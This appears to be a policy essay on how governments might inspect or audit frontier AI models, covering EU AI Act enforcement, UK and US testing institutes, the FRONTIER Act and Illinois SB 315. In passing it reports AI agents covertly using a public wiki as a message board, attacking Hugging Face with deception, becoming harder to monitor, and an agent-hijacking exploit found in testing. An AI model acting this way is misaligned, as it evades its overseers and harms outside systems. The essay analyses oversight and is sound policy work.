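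If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs at least preliminary evidence that the provider broke the Act. If the provider appears to have followed every rule, the Commission could not use this power, even against a dangerous model, and would have to go through Articles 92 and 93.

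### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. All recipients had to answer questions about the general duties, and providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

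Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the Commission's requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets a second one before it faces a fine for not answering.

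Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some companies received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been among these at first. Both had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but by mid-October the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

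The duty to report incidents has also had its first test. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the law requires reports "without undue delay" and that OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the public did. Without the arrival date, the public cannot tell whether the report was late.

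On September 11 the same spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December it had announced no recall or fine, and no evaluation under Article 92. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September and began testing both, but ENISA has no Article 92 power of its own. So far the Commission has mostly asked written questions and has not used the wide access that its July regulation describes.

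Four months is a short time, and the law requires the AI Office to request documents before conducting evaluations when checking compliance. Christoph notes that the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also produced investigations but no fines in its first year. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

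It is also legally unclear whether the Commission's inspection powers, the strongest in the world, cover incidents that happen during testing, even though these incidents best justify the powers. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The summer's incidents happened during tests, and Constantin cites lawyers who say the exemption puts them outside the Commission's powers. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so the Commission has a decent argument when the company also sells the model. Its argument is weakest for a research prototype that never goes on sale, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. The doubt will remain until a court or a new law settles it.

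### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory power to enter a company's premises or demand access to a model. Developers agree to give it early access to their models, and it tests them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then shares its findings with the developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works in much the same way. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

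Voluntary testing can find serious flaws. In 2025 OpenAI described the two institutes' tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two unknown security flaws that, combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, would have let an attacker take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The British testers received versions of the model without safeguards and non-public details of its defenses, and they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

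A legal order would probably not have improved on this. A company that invites testers explains its systems and has engineers ready to fix what they find, whereas a company under investigation has lawyers read every answer first. This is the best argument for leaving the arrangement voluntary, and the Commission seems to partly agree, since it favors dialogues. But, as with METR's investigation, the company sets the terms, and nobody has to act on the findings.

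In June 2026 the White House adopted a more formal version of the same idea in Executive Order 14409, which tells a small group of national security officials to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. A model that exceeds the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

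The order's timing is right because the government sees the model before most users do. But participation is voluntary, and the benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

### Bills for federal inspection

Several proposals in Congress would replace the invitation with a legal duty. None had become law by early December 2026.

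Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these proposals in September 2025. Their bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before deploying them and hand over code, weights and training data on request. A developer that deployed its model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

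A newer bill by Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner dates from September 24, 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors is a Senate bill that the Republican majority leader John Thune, his colleague Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating when Reuters reported on it in September. Its text had not yet been published. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,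 2026) describes the main dispute as being over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

That dispute matters more than it may seem, because if the developer runs the tests, the government would be deciding on the company's own account of the risk. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is stronger on evidence, because officials would do the testing, and the Senate draft is more explicit about stopping a release. A complete system of public inspection would need both. (In the House, the FRONTIER Act would add emergency orders to a system that relies mainly on private auditors.)

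The prospects for legislation are uncertain. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In November the Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centers, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. But Trump can veto what they pass. Any bills that haven't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

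### Staff and skill

Even a broad legal power is of little use to an agency that can't understand what it receives. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) developed this concern in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They asked whether each of four popular tools (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) was technically possible, could be run by an existing institution, and suited the harm it was meant to prevent. Proposals often failed one of these tests. They also warned that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict, so a regulator told to pursue all of them has to make trade-offs that the law doesn't settle.

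The budget figures support the worry. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. METR's single investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, equal to 4% of that maximum before salaries. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed amendments to authorize $100 million and remove a cap on expert hires, but withdrew both for the time being.

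The AI Office has similar problems. Christoph described the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff work on general-purpose models by 2030. The office now also supervises many AI systems that run on their provider's own model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

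Governments can get some of the expertise they lack from outside advisers. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But panel members advise alongside other work, and the panel first met in person only on November 23, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They can help decide what to look for, and a few could join an evaluation, but authorities still need people to read the logs.

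The British institute is the best reply to the objection that governments lack expertise, because it shows that a government can build a team that frontier companies take seriously. Its failure in July shows that skilled teams can still have accidents, which is an argument for holding public testers to strict safety rules of their own. The argument is stronger for private testers, who have fewer resources for security. A budget of $100 million a year would be small for the federal government, and lawmakers who refuse to spend it can't fairly treat the lack of expertise as unavoidable.

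The problem of fit that Guha and colleagues raise is harder to solve with funding. An agency can have excellent staff and still inspect the wrong thing, such as a finished product when the danger is in the company's test environment. The European dispute over the research exemption looks like an example.

### Secret judgments and misuse of power

An inspector who can stop a model can do so for bad reasons, and the Federation of American Scientists raises a version of this concern about Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, helps set the standard for covered models and then makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, the companies that get early access to the most advanced models.

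Some secrecy is justified. A public benchmark for offensive cyber abilities would help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The Federation accepts this and doesn't ask for publication. It wants federally funded research centers, whose staff already work on classified projects and whose contracts restrict outside work, to assess models and the standards as a separate party. The government would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes are modest and would require little of the security agencies, and the second involves almost no secret information.

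The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives the concern more weight. After the company insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood.

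The dispute is about what the government buys, and nobody used an inspection to punish Anthropic. But the Department of Defense, which called Anthropic a security risk, includes the NSA, whose director decides by a secret standard which of the company's models to examine before release. Even if the officials are fair, the company has little means of checking, and a developer that expects retaliation may share less with the testers.

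This objection applies more to particular designs than to public inspection itself. Under the EU rules, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, show the company the evidence before fining it, and defend its decisions in court. The Senate draft would allow a challenge in federal court. Both would force a government to give reasons to a judge, although neither would stop a determined one from abusing its power. The absence of an inspection law also gives a company little protection, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed.

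A civilian agency with public standards and no contracts with the developers would have fewer conflicts of interest than a military one. But it would still answer to a government that wants its own country's companies to win, so it could inspect them too leniently. This is one argument for using inspectors who are independent of both the state and the developer.

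## Mandatory audits by independent private auditors

Supporters of mandatory private audits want the law to make developers hire auditors who are independent of both the developer and the state. They also want a public agency to oversee the auditors, who might otherwise go easy on the companies that pay them. Private firms would do most of the technical work, so the agency wouldn't have to recruit a large staff of AI experts.

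### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind this position in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures don't know enough to write good technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies accountable to nobody. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. The regulators would compete for customers, and every company would have to hire one. The government would revoke the license of any regulator that failed to deliver the outcome.

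Suppose the required outcome is that a model doesn't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. One private regulator might attack the model with prompts written by biologists, while another might insist that only vetted scientists can use its biology features. Officials would only need to find out whether the models each regulator approved were safe, not decide in advance which method is better. Competition would reward the cheapest method that worked.

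The weakness is that private regulators' customers are the companies they regulate, which may prefer the most lenient regulator. The threat of losing its license has to outweigh a regulator's incentive to satisfy that preference, and this works best when failures are common enough to count. An agency could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their accident rates. But if a careless AI regulator approves models that together carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, it has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of a clean record after ten years. A careful regulator with a risk of 0.1% a year has a 99% chance. Their records would probably look identical for most of that decade, so the agency would have to judge their methods and near misses, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

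### From disclosure to audits in the states

No American state has created such a market, but Illinois has made audits compulsory. The earlier laws in California and New York rely on disclosure and do not require an outside audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on frameworks and a shorter deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

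| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 | None | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Annual compliance audit | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed | Annual compliance audit for large developers, plus an adequacy assessment for very large ones | 72 hours |

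The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice because the big developers operate in all three states.

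Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires annual audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. The audits cover the law's rules on frameworks and transparency.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety. It doesn't need a license, and no agency has to approve it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

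The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The auditor has no explicit right to interview engineers or test the model, because the access clause mentions only materials.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor must also disclose its methods, the information it reviewed, and the people who took part and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

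Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Even if these officials request the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but the auditor could be the only outsider who ever reads the passages about the most serious weakness. Withholding the full report from officials seems a mistake, because the law already exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests.

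The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which preceded the final version, capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers could be penalized for skipping the audit or breaking their own frameworks, and only the attorney general could sue. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### How a weak framework passes

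A hypothetical developer's framework requires a test of 200 multiple-choice biology questions before each public release. If the model gets more than 90% right, the company must add "further safeguards" and a vice president must approve the release. The new model scores 94%. The company adds a filter that blocks any request containing one of 40 words, most of them names of well-known toxins. The vice president approves the release, and the company describes all of this accurately in its safety report.

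The auditor finds the test log, filter and dated approval that the developer promised, so the developer passes, even though anyone can get past the filter by describing a toxin without naming it.

SB 315 doesn't clearly prevent this. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The auditor must recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes but has no duty to comment on the filter's quality. The developer could also raise its threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing the score, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

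A compliance audit can encourage companies to write weak frameworks. If a company pays a penalty for breaking its own rules, its lawyers will prefer rules that are easy to keep. A company that promises to hire expert biologists to attack its model for a month takes on a legal risk that a company promising only a word filter avoids.

Still, these audits would help settle some disputes, such as whether OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to the records could have given a second opinion. Publishing frameworks also lets critics point out weak ones, although those critics may not know how weak the safeguards are.

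### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to close this gap is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives that would have outsiders assess whether the biggest developers' safeguards are adequate. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In June, Obernolte, a California Republican, and his main partner, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had circulated a much broader discussion draft, which Trahan's office published as *The Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft already contained a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

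The July bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a third party for an annual compliance audit.
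- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an IVO.

Because a company must meet both financial tests, a start-up that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor an IVO, however dangerous its model. This gap is odd because the bill covers risks from internal use. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it within the law.

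The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, with two improvements. The auditor gets access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were specific enough, the developer with the 40-word filter might have to write a better framework before anyone audited it.

#### What the IVO does

The IVO examines the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards, and judges whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". So it would have to say whether the word filter was good enough. At least every six months, it must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so officials don't have to wait for the company to tell them about problems. The report must disclose any material limit on the IVO's access.

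The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the IVO later decides that new information undermines an earlier conclusion, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to reproduce an IVO's findings. This arrangement suits fast-moving AI development much better than an annual visit.

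The bill doesn't directly penalize a developer for having inadequate safeguards. Its fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing access or not responding to a report. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrective action compulsory. Otherwise, the pressure on developers to improve their safeguards comes from the published findings and the possibility of an emergency order.

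#### Getting and losing a license

An applicant for a license must submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, who will do the work, and how it will make sure developers fix the problems it finds. The Under Secretary must determine that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate.

An IVO loses its license if its plan is materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It can also lose its license if a model it has verified fails to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. In that case, it can defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make the fix.

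This last rule comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea of judging private regulators by results. The rule gives an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. It could also lead to long, defensive reports, because an IVO that lists 80 possible weaknesses is more likely to have mentioned the one that matters.

The license would be nearly the only check on an IVO's conduct, since the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would assess models without some protection from lawsuits over billion-dollar disasters, but protection this broad also removes the fear of being sued for ordinary carelessness.

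#### Referrals and emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

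The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control directive for that purpose, as it may have done with Claude Fable 5 in June. It could presumably still act on other national security grounds.

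Under the federal bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning what had happened, because the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Illinois counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so its law might not have covered the attack unless the agents' deception brought it under another clause. But even under the federal bill, an IVO might not have referred the attack to the Secretary, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

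### Can an auditor weigh benefits against catastrophe?

All of the IVO's work depends on the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. On the natural reading, expected benefits must exceed the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do.

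If an IVO estimates that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the model passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 4%. An IVO that puts the chance at 1% calculates an expected loss of $5 billion and approves the safeguards. Another that puts it at 6% calculates $30 billion and rejects them. Both could be competent and honest, and neither has a record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is right. The benefits are hardly easier to estimate, and specialists in biological weapons or computer security have no particular skill in doing so.

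The standard can also let a developer skip cheap precautions. In the case of the IVO that estimated a 1% chance, a $10 million filter that reduced the chance to 0.1% would prevent $4.5 billion in expected losses. The model would still pass without it, because $20 billion already exceeds $5 billion. In American negligence cases, courts often consider whether a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. That would be a better test for an IVO, and usually an easier one, because it would require only a rough estimate of how much one safeguard helps.

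The standard also has a fairness problem. It allows more risk for more useful models, but customers and shareholders may get most of the benefits while people who never use the models share the danger. The case for public oversight began with this kind of harm to outsiders.

In the standard's defense, a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. Drug regulators also routinely weigh benefits against risks, though they can measure both in clinical trials. The bill also lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each IVO's methods in advance. An approved plan could turn the standard into questions an auditor can answer, such as whether expert attackers get past the safeguards within 100 hours.

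That would probably make the standard workable, but the officials who approved the plan would then have decided how much risk is acceptable. This is a political judgment, and it would be better for Congress or the Under Secretary to make it openly than for auditors to conceal it in their calculations.

### Who supports the bill, and where it stands

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework so far and praised its plan for a competitive market of verifiers. OpenAI also supports this approach, which is some evidence that a large developer can accept compulsory audits, though a company may also support it because it prefers one federal law to a growing number of state laws. Trahan's office describes the supporters as a broad coalition that includes independent AI safety organizations.

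Other safety advocates are less happy. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary*, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state laws the bill is aimed at. When the June draft came out, Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

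The complaint about whistleblowers is well founded. The June draft had a section protecting them from retaliation, but the July bill dropped it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could therefore use this channel but would have no new protection against being fired for it. The omission also weakens the audits, because an IVO relies on staff to tell it where to look. Congress could easily fix this by restoring the section from the June draft.

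Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a different design, in a confidential bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

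There is a decent argument for unlicensed evaluators, because licensing takes time, keeps out small research groups and gives officials a way to exclude auditors they dislike. But without licenses the government can't stop a lenient auditor from working, and developers can seek one out. Hadfield and Clark's theory relies on the threat of losing a license to prevent this, so it is surprising that the company Clark co-founded left licensing out.

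The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On September 16, Obernolte, Trahan and eight other House members urged House leaders to act on AI legislation. Their letter, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), called the recent incidents "warning shots". The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

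On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to a copy of her announcement from Targeted News Service. The thresholds and deadlines above come from the July bill. The bill lapses in January, so the update may matter mostly as a draft for the next Congress.

### Who would do the audits?

The bill's sponsors seem to expect a shortage of auditors. Very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If no qualified organization applied, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

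Requiring independence makes the shortage worse, because qualified people who used to work for a developer may still own its shares or hope to return. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the result. A small firm could therefore bring in a biologist or a security specialist, but this wouldn't increase the number of people with those skills.

A shortage would also weaken the threat to revoke licenses. If only two IVOs could handle the largest developers and one performed badly, revoking its license would leave the other with a monopoly and perhaps more work than it could do. Officials might put up with poor audits to avoid that. It would therefore make sense to fund training and new audit firms before the duty takes effect, so that officials could revoke a bad auditor's license and still have several good ones available.

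AI could do part of a compliance audit, which involves comparing many records with a written rule, such as checking that each test came before the release it was meant to inform. Models can read far more logs than people can, and a human auditor can check a sample of their findings.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder to automate. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE*, which asks models to choose between two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) and found that newer models did no better.

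Auditing a company and choosing a promising research proposal both require judgment about which safety measures are likely to work, and there is little sign so far that AI has it. The tasks differ, and a model might do better at auditing if it had logs and test results. For now, AI is more likely to relieve the shortage of people who check compliance than the shortage of people who can judge whether safety measures are adequate.

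The strongest AI models an audit firm could use come from the companies it would audit. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models while investigating OpenAI's agents. An IVO could use a competitor's model instead, but it might then have to send the audited developer's secrets to the competitor's servers.

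## The innovation and growth case against audit mandates

Even with plenty of competent auditors, an audit mandate would take developers time and money, and its critics think it would do society more harm than good. Many of them share the outlook of Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build new things without prior approval, and contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which requires that approval. Thierer would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

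The Trump administration and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) make similar arguments. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in rules that spare them. The arguments are independent, so a critic who is wrong about China may still be right about small companies.

### Money and staff taken from research

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), writing for a16z, warn in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that complex compliance rules divert resources from building products. The concern is stronger for audits, because the people who can answer an auditor's technical questions are often the ones who build, test or secure the models. Suppose a developer has 40 safety researchers, and an assessment every six months occupies 10 of them for six weeks. The assessments would take about 6% of the team's time, and some of the displaced work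 would be safety research.

The monetary cost of an audit is a small share of what the covered companies spend. The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A hypothetical audit costing $10 million a year would equal about 3% of the smallest covered developer's average annual AI spending. Failures, like audits, take staff away from research. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training and moved people to security. An audit that prevented one such pause could easily pay for itself, although an annual audit would probably have missed that problem.

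### Poor tests fixed in law

Thierer also argues that legislators are acting before anyone knows which rules work. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he proposed a "learning period" to prevent premature regulation.

The short history of AI rules gives him some support. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, roughly the number of its weights. Appenzeller and Perault write that two years later, that limit would have covered almost every developer with a competitive model. Safety tests can also be wrong from the start. In one test, only one of ten supposed violations of OpenAI's rules turned out to be clear. If a law had required that test, every developer would have had to report a misleading number, and auditors would have confirmed it.

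But a legislature can require an audit without writing the test into the statute. The FRONTIER Act leaves the methods to licensed assessors. However, it fixes its computing threshold in law, so the critics are right on that point.

A moratorium is also uninformative unless someone collects evidence during it, and much of that evidence is in the companies' records. Thierer's answer is to put federal testers in charge. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that CAISI and its parent agency should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and funding. Depending on how much authority he has in mind, this could come close to the public inspection that other critics oppose.

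### Fixed costs, incumbents and capture

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that small firms lack the scale to spread the fixed costs of state regulation. The Free State Foundation (2026) made the same argument about a Senate draft by the Republican Marsha Blackburn that includes licensing and federal testing. It said that established developers might cope but start-ups would suffer most. If the costs drive small developers out, customers will have fewer choices and the largest companies will face less competition.

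The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

Appenzeller and Perault accept exemptions but argue that most thresholds use the wrong measure. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that another spent $40 million to train, it is unclear whether the first developer's cost should count as $10 million or $50 million. Revenue is much easier to establish, and a company with large revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. This is a good practical argument, and Illinois already combines a revenue threshold with one for computing power.

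One threshold they mention is the $550 billion cutoff from an earlier competition bill. Applied to revenue, it would exempt both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were behind the summer's best-known incidents. Revenue also shows whether a company can afford an audit but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, so exempting more start-ups raises the chance of missing a dangerous model.

An exemption doesn't prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers could help write audit standards that match their own methods. A newcomer with a different and perhaps better approach to safety would then have to persuade auditors trained in those methods. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about auditor licensing in the House discussion draft of June 2026. It also saw a benefit in private auditors, who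 might stop officials from using unfounded safety claims against companies the officials dislike.

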